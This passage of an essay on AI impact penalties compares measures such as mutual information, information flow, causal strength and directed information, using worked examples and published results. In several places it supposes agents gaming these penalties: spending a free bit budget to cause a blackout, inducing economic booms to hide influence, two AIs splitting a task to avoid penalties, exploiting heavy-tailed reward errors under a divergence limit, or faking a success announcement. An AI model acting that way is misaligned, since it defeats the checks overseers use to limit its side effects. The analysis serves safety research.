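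Now suppose a controller keeps a room at a steady temperature. Each hour the weather changes the temperature by D, which is +1 or −1 degree with equal probability. The controller measures this disturbance and applies the opposite, A = −D, so the temperature relative to its target is T = D + A = 0. The thermometer reading is the same every hour, so it provides 0 bits about the controller's action. Adding the disturbance to s still gives 0 bits, because anyone who knows the disturbance already knows the action.

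But the temperature is steady only because of the controller. If a coin toss set the heating instead, T would be 0 half the time, +2 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time. The entropy of T would be 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit would remain given the coin toss, so the mutual information between T and the coin toss would be 0.5 bits.

### Setting the action from outside

The coin toss is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside and cuts the variable's dependence on its usual causes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, writes p(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody forces X to take the value x. The ordinary p(y | x) is the probability of y when somebody observes that X has the value x.

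Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, describes an intervention as surgery on a system's equations. The café has four:

- weather = a fair coin toss
- rain = weather
- forecast = weather, but wrong one time in ten
- umbrellas = forecast

Intervening on the umbrellas means replacing the last equation with "umbrellas = out". The equation for rain doesn't contain the umbrellas, so the chance of rain stays at 50%. Someone who sees the umbrellas out on an ordinary day should expect rain with probability 90%.

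In 2008 Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, who had also co-invented empowerment, used interventions to define *information flow*:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

The sum in the denominator runs over all values x′ that X could take. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that removing every "do" from the formula gives ordinary mutual information. For the umbrellas, p(rain | do(x)) is 0.5 whichever x the experimenter picks, so every logarithm is zero and the flow is zero. For the heating, T = 0 has probability 0.5 after either action, and so also on average, which means that outcome contributes nothing. The other outcome has probability 0.5 after the action that can produce it and 0.25 on average, so it contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

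Ay and Polani also defined a conditional version, which holds other variables fixed by intervention. It gives zero for the heating controller when the disturbance is held fixed, because the formula uses the controller's own action probabilities and the controller has only one response to each disturbance.

Both versions fail on the staircase lamp from earlier, which lights when its two switches disagree. Suppose a coin toss sets the upper switch and an agent always moves the lower one to match. The lamp then stays dark only because of the agent. If an experimenter sets the lower switch instead, the lamp lights half the time whichever position is chosen, so the unconditional flow is zero. If the experimenter also fixes the upper switch, the agent's rule allows only one position for the lower switch, so the conditional flow is zero too.

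### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, used the same kind of circuit as an argument for a different measure. They draw the direct causes in a system as arrows between variables, without loops, and ask how strong each arrow is. They want the answer to satisfy five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without those arrows is still consistent with the statistics.
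- If the whole diagram is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X; Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values.
- The strength of X → Y is at least I(X; Y | Z), where Z stands for Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five.

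Their own measure treats an arrow as a wire. Somebody cuts the wire from X to Y and feeds the loose end with random values, drawn as often as X normally takes them but independent of everything else. *Causal strength* is the divergence between the system's normal behaviour and its behaviour after the cut:

C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z) ].

The staircase lamp is normally always dark. If somebody cuts the wire from the lower switch and replaces its signal with coin tosses, the lamp is dark half the time, so the causal strength is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. The heating controller also scores 1 bit, because the temperature is normally always on target and would be on target half the time after the cut. The umbrellas score 0 because they don't affect the rain.

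The team proved that

C(X → Y) = I(X; Y | Z) + D( p(y | z) ‖ p_cut(y | z) ),

where p_cut is the distribution after the cut and the divergence is an average over z. Conditional mutual information therefore underestimates causal strength unless X is independent of Y's other causes, in which case the last term vanishes. The controller and the staircase agent are extreme cases, with 0 bits of conditional mutual information and 1 bit from the last term. An impact penalty of the form I(A; V | s) is least reliable for an agent that responds closely to its surroundings, as most useful agents do.

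Janzing and colleagues explain cutting an arrow with the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from "wants the vaccine" to "gets infected" means giving the same number of doses to people at random. The arrow's causal strength is the resulting change in the pattern of infections.

Strengths of single arrows don't add up in a simple way. Suppose an agent gives all fifteen members of a committee the same instruction, chosen by a coin toss, and the committee decides by majority. Cutting the arrows from any seven members to the decision changes nothing, because the other eight still agree, so each arrow has zero strength. Cutting all fifteen gives 1 bit. When one source feeds many targets, the total strength can instead exceed the information in the source. If a thousand variables each copy the same coin toss, the arrows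 from the coin have a total strength of 1,000 bits. The power button would score a million bits in a diagram with an arrow to every house and 1 bit if a single variable represented the whole network, so causal strength has the same problem as adding up the information in separate variables.

The answer also depends on the kind of intervention. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three authors who write a document in turn, each adding a section and passing it on. The last author influenced all three sections if influence means what an author could have changed, but only one if it means what an author added. The paper measures what each variable adds by changing only the part of it that its causes don't determine. By that measure, an agent that carries out its instructions exactly contributes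 nothing, whatever the instructions are.

### Two series that copy each other

An agent acts many times, so a designer may want to compare a whole series of actions with a whole series of world states. *Transfer entropy*, a common measure for this purpose, is the information that the past of one series provides about the next value of another, for someone who already knows the other's own past:

I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y).

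Ay and Polani found a case in which transfer entropy fails to detect influence. Suppose two shops set their prices every morning by copying the other's price from the day before. Both started out expensive or both started out cheap, with equal probability. Each shop's price completely determines the other's next price, but a shop's own past prices are already enough to predict its next one, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Causal strength is 1 bit, because replacing the rival's price with a random one would make the shop's own next price random.

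Janzing and colleagues admit that this example is slightly unfair, since no observer could tell these shops apart from two that ignore each other. They therefore add copying errors, which make the influence detectable. Their formulas give the following results.

| Chance of a copying error | Transfer entropy (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
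| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Causal strength and transfer entropy nearly agree when the influence is weak. As the copying improves, causal strength approaches 1 bit and transfer entropy falls back to zero.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found a similar gap in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each switch on or off depending on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule they studied, patterns called gliders travel across a regularly repeating background. The average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 if the observer also knew the state of the neighbour's other neighbour, while the information flow was 0.523 bits. In the background, transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's past was enough to predict its future. Information flow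 there was about as high as in the gliders, since forcing a cell into a different state would have changed its neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko think both results are correct. Transfer entropy measures how much a source helps predict an outcome. An impact penalty needs information flow, which measures how much changing the source would change the outcome.

Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, traces the failure to a step in calculating conditional mutual information. Suppose, for example, that two robots always press their buttons together, but only the second button is wired to the lamp. The lamp provides 1 bit about the first robot's action and, given that action, 0 bits about the second's. This accounting attributes all the influence to the first robot, whose button is disconnected. The calculation uses the probability of light given the first button as if a wire ran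 from that button to the lamp. Ay calls this imaginary wire a "ghost channel".

He fixes this by grouping together any values of an input that the actual mechanism treats identically. Both positions of the disconnected button then count as one, so the first robot gets 0 bits and the second gets 1, and the total is still 1 bit. For series like the shops' prices, the revised measure rises to 1 bit as the copying becomes perfect.

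### Agents that react to what they see

Directed information also deals with sequences, and researchers designed it for two-way communication. If Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Oⁿ the observations that follow them one by one, then

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹),

where Aⁱ is the first i actions and Oⁱ⁻¹ the observations before the i-th. Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, for someone who knows all the earlier ones.

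*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law for directed information. The ordinary mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the information that runs from earlier observations into later actions. Suppose an agent records the previous day's weather in a diary each morning, and each day's weather is a fair coin toss. Over 30 days the diary and the weather share 29 bits. All of them run from the weather to the diary, so the directed information from the agent to the weather is zero.

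Directed information doesn't correct the umbrella example in the same way. If the sequences contain only umbrellas and rain, it is 0.53 bits a day, because the weather affects both and the forecast, which connects the weather to the umbrellas, is missing. Counting the forecast as an observation brings it to zero. Directed information can also understate influence. It is zero for the heating controller once the disturbance is among the controller's observations, and Janzing and colleagues note that it has the same problem as transfer entropy on series that copy each other.

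Raginsky showed what directed information has to do with interventions. The directed information from Y to X equals the average divergence between two forecasts of Y, one by somebody who sees the value of X and one by somebody who sets it:

I(Y → X) = Σ p(x) D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | do(x)) ).

If this divergence is zero, watching the system is as good as experimenting on it. If it equals the mutual information between X and everything else in the system, X has no effect on the rest. In the umbrella example, observing the umbrellas puts the chance of rain at 90% or 10%, while intervening on them leaves it at 50%. The divergence is 0.53 bits, equal to the mutual information. For the heating controller, the divergence is 1 bit although the mutual information is zero, because the temperature is always on target when the controller chooses the action but only half the time when someone else sets it.

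Raginsky also gives a condition under which designers can work out the effect of an intervention from records alone. They need a set of variables Z, not themselves affected by X, that accounts for every other connection between X and Y. Then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z).

For the café, Z is the forecast. Lizier and Prokopenko warn that the method works only if every relevant combination has occurred. An agent that always follows the forecast never puts out umbrellas when the forecast is dry, so its records contain no examples of what happens when it does.

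Directed information has also changed the definition of empowerment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts the steps. The original definition assumes the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy let the agent react along the way and replaced mutual information with directed information. Abel and colleagues then extended the measure to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, because the older formula requires both sequences to have the same length and start at the beginning. Their version conditions on everything that happened before each observation, which removes the effect of earlier events that could have influenced both the actions and the observations. They also define the reverse quantity, *plasticity*, as how much an agent's observations can influence its actions, and prove that an agent's plasticity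 equals its environment's empowerment.

The generalised measure would let a designer measure how today's actions affect next year's observations, but it can miss lasting damage because it conditions on everything in between. If a robot breaks a vase today, the vase will be visibly broken tomorrow and still broken in a year. Given tomorrow's observation, next year's adds no information about the action, so the directed information from today's action to next year's observation is zero. Because the measure counts information when it first arrives, a designer who wanted to penalise lasting damage would have to include the day on which the damage appears or not condition on the earlier observations.

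### The average causal effect

Medical researchers and economists usually measure causes differently. The average causal effect of a cause with two values is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

where E is the average. It keeps the units of the outcome. Schamberg and colleagues compare it with mutual information using the example of a lottery. The average causal effect of winning on a person's monthly spending is a large number of dollars, however rarely people win. The mutual information between winning and spending can't exceed the entropy of winning, which for odds of one in ten million is about 0.0000025 bits. Schamberg and colleagues put the difference this way: the average causal effect concerns *winning* the lottery, while mutual information concerns the lottery.

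An impact penalty based on the average causal effect would count 0.98 broken vases for going through the vase instead of around it, even if the robot always goes through. It would also count the full million houses for the power button.

The average causal effect also misses some influences, because an action can change the distribution of outcomes without changing their average. Suppose an agent can stake a town's savings on a fair double-or-nothing bet. The average amount left is the same with or without the bet, so the average causal effect is zero dollars. But if the agent bets half the time, the savings afterwards provide 1 bit of information about whether it bet. Janzing and colleagues reject the measure for this reason, using the example of the staircase circuit, in which moving one switch leaves the average brightness the same.

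| Case | Mutual information | Information flow | Causal strength | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas and rain | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heating controller | 0 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 2 degrees |
| Staircase agent that matches the upper switch | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Robot that always goes through the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 vases |
| Double-or-nothing bet, taken half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

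Effects along different causal paths can also cancel out. Schamberg and colleagues consider a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of blood clots but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects balanced exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk, yet the arrows in the causal graph would still have positive causal strength. A designer who cares only about the final state of the world would prefer a measure that gives zero here.

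### Detecting when a robot can move an object

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) applied one of these measures to robot learning in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. A robot arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it, which is rare early in training, so they wanted a learning algorithm to recognise when the arm has influence. They defined *causal action influence* as the mutual information between the action and the object's next position in a given state, with every action equally likely. Choosing actions at random is an intervention, and they proved that if influence is present under one distribution that includes every action, it is present under all such distributions, though its size in bits varies. Averaged over states, the measure equals causal strength for any agent whose choices don't depend on the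 state.

To compute it, they trained a neural network to predict a normal distribution over the object's next position from the state and the action. For each state, they sampled 64 random actions and averaged the divergence between each action's predicted distribution and the mixture of all 64.

They tested the detector on a simple task in which an agent hits an object to slide it along a line, and on a simulated arm that picks up and places an object. The table gives the probability that each method ranked a moment with influence above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

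| Method | Sliding | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next position | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Contact signal from the simulator | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights of a transformer network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The team then trained the arm with the score as its only reward, and within 2,000 attempts it learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When the team added the score to the reward for the task, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than with the task reward alone. Replaying past attempts more often when they had more influence made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than a standard method of choosing which experiences to replay.

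These results are good evidence that a program can learn to estimate influence in a small simulated world, but an impact penalty would need more than this method provides. The method assumes that the program sees the full state and already knows which variables describe which object, and the team found that networks sometimes failed to learn the connection between action and object. It measures influence only one step ahead, and the team left influence that passes from one object to another for later research. Like empowerment, the score depends on the situation and not on the action taken. An arm that moves away from a nearby object scores the same as one that knocks the object over, because in both cases a different action would have led to a different result.

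Later work has mostly used the measure to get more out of training data. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses it to generate additional training examples from recorded ones and reports that this helps robots cope with unfamiliar arrangements of objects. It too leaves out most influence between objects. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines generated examples with a reward for causally informed actions, and removing either part made robot arms learn less well. *WhatIf* (2026) proposes a more literal intervention, copying the simulator at a chosen moment and running different actions from the same state with the same random numbers, so that any difference between the copies is due to the action. This test would detect the staircase agent's influence, since flipping its switch in one copy would light the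 lamp.

### Objections that interventions remove, and those that remain

Interventions remove the objection about shared causes, because an agent's score no longer includes things it only predicts, however closely its behaviour follows the rain or the stock market. Designers who can set the agent's actions also no longer need to record everything it responds to. The heating controller gets a positive score, but the staircase agent gets one only when the intervention cuts the wire or copies the world.

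An experimenter who sets the robot's route must still decide how often to choose each route, and the score depends on those frequencies. Intervening also doesn't make the score reflect the size of the effect, so pressing the power button half the time still gives 1 bit of information flow to the power network as a whole.

Tiny effects are a harder problem because they are real effects. If two worlds were identical, including their random numbers, and someone released a butterfly in only one, their weather would eventually differ because of the butterfly. Even with a causal measure, designers would therefore still need to use coarse-graining or count only foreseeable effects.

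Some actions, such as blacking out a city, are too harmful to assign at random in an experiment. For the actions that matter most, p(v | do(a)) therefore has to come from a model of the world, and if the agent has never taken an action, there are no records to check the model's forecast against.

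## Why completing a task puts information into the world

A measure that counted only the foreseeable effects an agent causes would still count the agent's finished work. A robot that fetches a parcel changes the parcel's position, and that position is evidence of what the robot did. Designers can use information theory to calculate the minimum number of bits a job needs before they decide how heavily to penalise them.

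### Delivering whichever result someone asks for

Suppose a warehouse stocks N = 1,024 products. A customer asks for one of them, with each equally likely, and a robot puts the right product on the counter 95% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Let G be the request and V the later state of the world, including the counter. An observer who doesn't know the request starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty about it. After seeing the counter, the observer guesses that the customer asked for the product on it, and is wrong with probability e = 0.05.

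Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain, and the proof takes two steps. Whether the guess was wrong is a yes-or-no matter with an entropy of

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

If the guess was right, nothing else is uncertain. If it was wrong, the customer wanted one of the other N − 1 products, which leaves at most log₂ (N − 1) bits. Hence

H(G | V) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ (N − 1), and so

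I(G; V) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1).

For the warehouse, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79 bits, so the later world must carry at least 9.21 bits about the request. The request affects the counter only through what the robot does, so by the data-processing inequality the robot's choice also shares at least 9.21 bits with the later world. Any robot whose choice shared fewer bits with the later world would have to bring the wrong product more often.

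The bound applies only to an observer who doesn't know the request, because someone who has read the order form can predict what a reliable robot will do.

### A single known task

When everyone knows the task, its cost appears in the divergence from a baseline, here the world in which the agent does nothing. Let P be the distribution of later worlds with the agent and Q the distribution without it. Suppose the desired outcome has probability q under Q and p under P. Divergence can't increase when somebody throws away detail, so reducing each world to one fact, whether the task succeeded, gives a lower bound:

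D(P ‖ Q) ≥ d(p ‖ q) = p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Raising an outcome from 1 in 1,000 to 95% therefore costs at least 0.95 × 9.89 − 0.05 × 4.32 = 9.18 bits.

This is almost the warehouse figure because both bounds use the same formula. If the robot served a request unrelated to the customer's, the product would match with probability 1/1,024, and d(0.95 ‖ 1/1,024) is 9.21 bits, the same as the warehouse figure. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives Fano-type bounds in this way, from the data-processing inequality and the divergence between two yes-or-no variables.

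Completing a task puts more information into the world the less likely the result was without the agent. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time adds at least 0.7 bits if the task would have been done anyway half the time, and at least 18.6 bits if the baseline chance was one in a million. The tasks for which people most need an agent, because nobody else would get them done, therefore add the most information.

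An agent usually pays more than this minimum. The full divergence splits into

D(P ‖ Q) = d(p ‖ q) + p D_success + (1 − p) D_failure,

where D_success is the divergence between the successful worlds with the agent and the successful worlds without it, and D_failure is the same for failures. The agent pays only the minimum if its successes look just like the successes that would have happened by luck. A natural way to exempt the task would be to drop the first term and penalise the rest, and Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals come close to doing so.

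### Bounds for a person's goals

The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extends the Fano argument to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. It concerns a robot that wants to help a person whose goal it doesn't know, so the goals are the person's and not the machine's. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ that follows from the present state s. The paper proves that

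B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ empowerment,

where A stands for the person's actions and I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from them to the states.

The floor B(s) comes from *individual power*, which in its simplest form is the logarithm of the sum of the person's chances of reaching each candidate goal if they tried. Someone who watches the events and guesses which goal the events satisfied will be right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a lower bound on the information the events carry about the goal. With 1,024 goals and a 95% chance of reaching each, individual power is 9.93 bits and the floor is 9.21 bits, the same as in the warehouse. The next inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, and the last holds because empowerment is a maximum.

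This version of Fano's inequality applies only if no sequence of events satisfies two goals. A second lower bound doesn't require that condition. It uses only how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and the share of all candidate goals that a typical sequence of events satisfies, and a company could estimate both averages from its logs. If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical sequence satisfies a tenth of the goals, revelation is at least d(0.8 ‖ 0.1) = 1.97 bits.

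The ordering held in every state of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, where the floor averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half of the revelation. The quantities can also be far apart. In one constructed case, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can connect the person's controls either to the four rooms that fulfil the goals or to seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. Connecting the switches gives 9 bits of empowerment and zero revelation. With the rooms, the person always succeeds, and there are 3.70 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of revelation.

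None of the inequalities holds in reverse, so a large amount of information doesn't mean that anyone got what they wanted. Suppose there are two goals, and pursuing either one achieves it 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that is the same for both. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If the controls are rewired so that pursuing each goal produces the other, an observer can still work out the goal just as well, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never succeeds, and the floor drops from 0.531 bits to zero.

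In the warehouse, too, an information penalty can be larger for a useless robot than for a useful one. A robot that always brings the product listed after the requested one in the catalogue never fills an order correctly, but an observer who knows this habit can work out every request from what it brings. Its deliveries put 10 bits about the requests into the world, more than the 9.21 bits needed by a robot that is right 95% of the time.

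### What an agent must sense

Some tasks consist of removing uncertainty, such as tidying a store room that people have left in an unknown state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much any controller can achieve this way. Let X be the initial state of the thing it controls, X′ the final state and C the controller's own state after it has looked. Then

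H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C),

where ΔH_blind is the largest amount of entropy that a controller could remove without looking. Each bit that the controller senses lets it remove at most one extra bit.

Touchette and Lloyd later gave a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once the controller has looked and is in state c, it acts like a blind controller on a system with fewer possible states. It can remove at most ΔH_blind of the remaining uncertainty, so on average at least H(X | C) − ΔH_blind is left. The final entropy H(X′) can't be smaller than that, and subtracting that bound from H(X) gives the limit.

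A standard example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't sense the bit's value, it can't reduce the bit's entropy. If it senses the value and flips every 1, the bit always ends at 0, so the controller has gained 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

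Suppose the store room has 1,024 equally likely arrangements and the robot can only rearrange things, so acting blind removes no uncertainty. To leave the room in the right arrangement 95% of the time, the robot has to reduce the entropy from 10 bits to at most 0.79. It must therefore sense at least 9.21 bits, the same number as before. *Proof Explained*, an online walk-through of the theorem, uses this as a test for agents, since an agent that removes more entropy than any blind policy could must have taken in information about its surroundings.

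The tidy room may carry no information about what the robot did, because it looks the same whatever mess the robot found. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every action removes the same amount of entropy, a controller makes full use of what it senses exactly when the final state has zero mutual information with the controller. A mutual-information penalty would miss this kind of work, while a penalty based on divergence from the untidy baseline would be at least 9.21 bits.

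Under this limit, an agent's influence can still far exceed the information it has sensed. Suppose a panel of a million switches is behind a lock with a 50-bit code. An agent that guesses the code gets in about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but one that has read the code can set all the switches as it likes, so sensing 50 bits gives it a million bits of influence. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_blind is the maximum over every possible starting situation, including those in which the agent's guess is right, so it already allows for a million bits.

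### A budget of free bits

Since a job needs a minimum number of bits, designers could give the agent that many free and penalise it only for the excess. The budget can't be much smaller than the minimum. These are the best success rates that the Fano bound allows in the warehouse:

| Bits allowed | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 9.2 | 95% |
| 10 | 100% |

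*Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) re-derives a result of this kind for algorithms that interact with their surroundings. If an algorithm's behaviour, averaged over the situations it might face, diverges from a reference by less than some threshold, it must fail with at least a certain probability.

A large enough allowance of bits without penalty lets the agent work, but the agent can also use those bits for things other than its task. If a city has a blackout on one night in 1,000, raising the chance of a blackout tonight to 95% takes 9.18 bits, the same as any other task with those odds. Steering a hurricane into a city that had a 1% chance of being hit takes only 6.0 bits at the same success rate. An agent whose task would go better during a blackout could use its allowance to cause one.

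Companies that train language models already use something like a bit budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the usual objective as the reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model's choices and the original model's. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. By the data-processing inequality, limiting how far the actions diverge also limits how far their outcomes diverge.

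Even so, as the paper's full title states, this penalty doesn't fix errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Even a small divergence budget can allow too much. Suppose the original model would take some action once in a trillion times and the trained model takes it once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.03 bits, so if the reward for that action is mistakenly enormous, the added reward outweighs the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on the task score would prevent this particular problem by limiting how much any single mistake could add to the score.

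Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found another weakness. The reference is often a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, and they proved that a limit on divergence from such a predictor can't be relied on to control an advanced agent. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. One reason is that an uncertain predictor gives some probability to things the trusted person would never do, so doing them adds few bits of divergence. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

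### Ignoring the message

Armstrong and Levinstein thought even a small amount of useful work might be incompatible with low impact, because the mere news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy or the future of AI. They therefore looked for ways to exempt the effects that people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest exemption covers an AI that is meant only to send a message O. The penalty compares the world with the AI on and the world with it off, given the same message in both. When the AI is off, a separate device produces a random message, so the same message is possible in both worlds. This comparison doesn't penalize the AI for writing something coherent, but it still penalizes the AI for also copying itself onto other computers.

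The penalty doesn't count any effects of the message. Suppose the message persuades a town to drain its reservoir. The town would also have drained it if the random device had happened to produce the same message, so the reservoir is empty in both worlds and the penalty is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message is as dangerous as before, and that the method only blocks the AI's other routes of influence.

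The exemption works worse when translated into mutual information. The natural formula is I(X; V | O), where X is whether the AI is on. A random device would almost never produce a coherent page of advice, so anyone who reads one already knows that the AI is on. The rest of the world then adds little information about X, and the penalty is close to zero even if the AI has taken over the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas avoid this by comparing the two cases directly, whatever their probabilities.

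Another fix is to put something else in the box that produces coherent messages when the AI is off, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages. A coherent message then no longer shows that the AI is on. But if the penalty also covers the message's content, the AI does best by imitating its substitute perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the substitute.

### Comparing only the worlds that succeed

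Armstrong and Levinstein next propose conditioning on an announcement of success. In their example, people want stock-market advice, and they announce that the AI's advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI gave the advice and they got rich with the world in which a random message made them rich.

To make the odds precise, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a list of a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one, or if it is off, a random process picks one. The announcement is that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the AI. By the earlier calculation, an AI that succeeds 95% of the time would ordinarily incur a penalty of at least 9.18 bits. The exemption removes that penalty, so the AI is penalized only for differences between its successes and lucky ones. They describe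 such an AI as a "probability pump", which raises the probability of a result that people might have achieved anyway.

They condition on the announcement rather than getting rich because the announcement is easier to define. Telling an AI to bring about the announcement would be dangerous because the AI could fake it. They argue that the announcement is safe here because they use it only to pick out successes in a world without the AI, where nobody has a reason to fake it.

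The argument works for stocks but not for difficult tasks, and Armstrong and Levinstein themselves ask that success without the AI not be too unlikely. Suppose people want a cure for a disease, the chance that a random message contains a working cure is 1 in a trillion, and the chance that doctors wrongly announce a cure is 1 in a million. Among the worlds in which the AI was off and doctors announced a cure anyway, there is one real cure for every million false ones. The AI's penalty is then lowest if its own world resembles one with a false announcement, in which patients keep dying of the disease. For the stocks, the same rate of false announcements would make only about one in a thousand announcements false.

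### Conditioning on the result

The more direct approach is to condition on the task itself. Let T be the task variable, for example whether a lamp is lit, and set R = I(A; V | T, s). Effects that depend on the agent only through T then add nothing to R. If the neighbours close their curtains because the lamp is lit, someone who already knows the lamp is lit learns nothing more about the agent's actions from the curtains.

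But conditioning can also create information between things that have no influence on each other. The staircase lamp is an example:

lamp = lower switch XOR upper switch.

Suppose the agent sets the lower switch and a neighbour sets the upper one, each by a separate coin toss. On its own, the upper switch provides 0 bits about the agent's choice. To someone who can see whether the lamp is lit, it provides 1 bit, because the upper switch and the lamp together determine the lower one. If V includes the upper switch, the agent gets the highest possible penalty even though it never touched that switch.

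Ruiz-Serra and colleagues encountered the same effect in their proof. Suppose a person's only action is to report whether a random event matched their goal. The goal and the event are independent, but anyone who hears the report can infer one from the other. They therefore had to use directed information instead of the ordinary data-processing inequality for the middle step.

Success often has more than one possible cause, and the effect then gives the agent bad incentives as well as a bad score. Suppose a company's shares rise if its AI adviser is on or if there is an economic boom, which happens one year in ten. The adviser has no influence on the economy, and is on or off with equal probability. Every year in which the shares rose with the adviser off was a boom year, compared with a tenth of the years in which it was on. If we know that the shares rose, learning the state of the economy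 therefore gives us 0.26 bits of information about whether the adviser was on. If the adviser could influence the economy, it could reduce this to zero by causing a boom every year it was on. Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-picking setup avoids the problem because chance affects only which stock the random process picks, and the rest of the economy is the same either way.

### Two machines that each do half the job

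Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how two AIs could have a large effect together without any of their actions being exempt from the penalty. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and the other, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each AI's penalty covers only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so the correct coordinate changes nothing of importance and Alice can give it without penalty, even if she is almost certain that Bob is on. Bob does the same, and the laser hits the asteroid.

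This works only for a job that people can divide into parts that are useless on their own, and only if neither machine finds out that the other is running. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and nobody could predict what they would do.

### The pink cars

The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the task. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink with as few side effects as possible. People will see that their cars have changed colour, and the instruction presumably had a purpose that depends on this. We would not want the AI to reduce the mutual information by interfering with people's eyesight. Curing cancer also has many such consequences, including lower hospital incomes and a larger world population.

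If an AI's task is to paint cars pink, exempting every consequence of the cars being pink from the impact penalty allows too much, because the AI might use pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves and eat some bystanders. Conditioning the mutual information on whether the cars are pink solves part of this problem. Owners gasp at a pink car however it was painted, so their gasps provide no information about the method, while a swarm of nanomachines does. But if the AI is equally likely to use ordinary paint or nanomachines, the later world provides 1 bit about the method, and both methods incur the same penalty. To penalize only the nanomachines, the designers need a baseline in which somebody else painted the cars.

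Arbital considers a general rule that would let an AI cause whatever most methods of doing its task would cause. For example, most ways of painting cars pink lead to people noticing, and only a few lead to self-replicating machines. The article argues that this is probably not the real distinction. If an AI has to shut down a nuclear power plant, its operators want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount.

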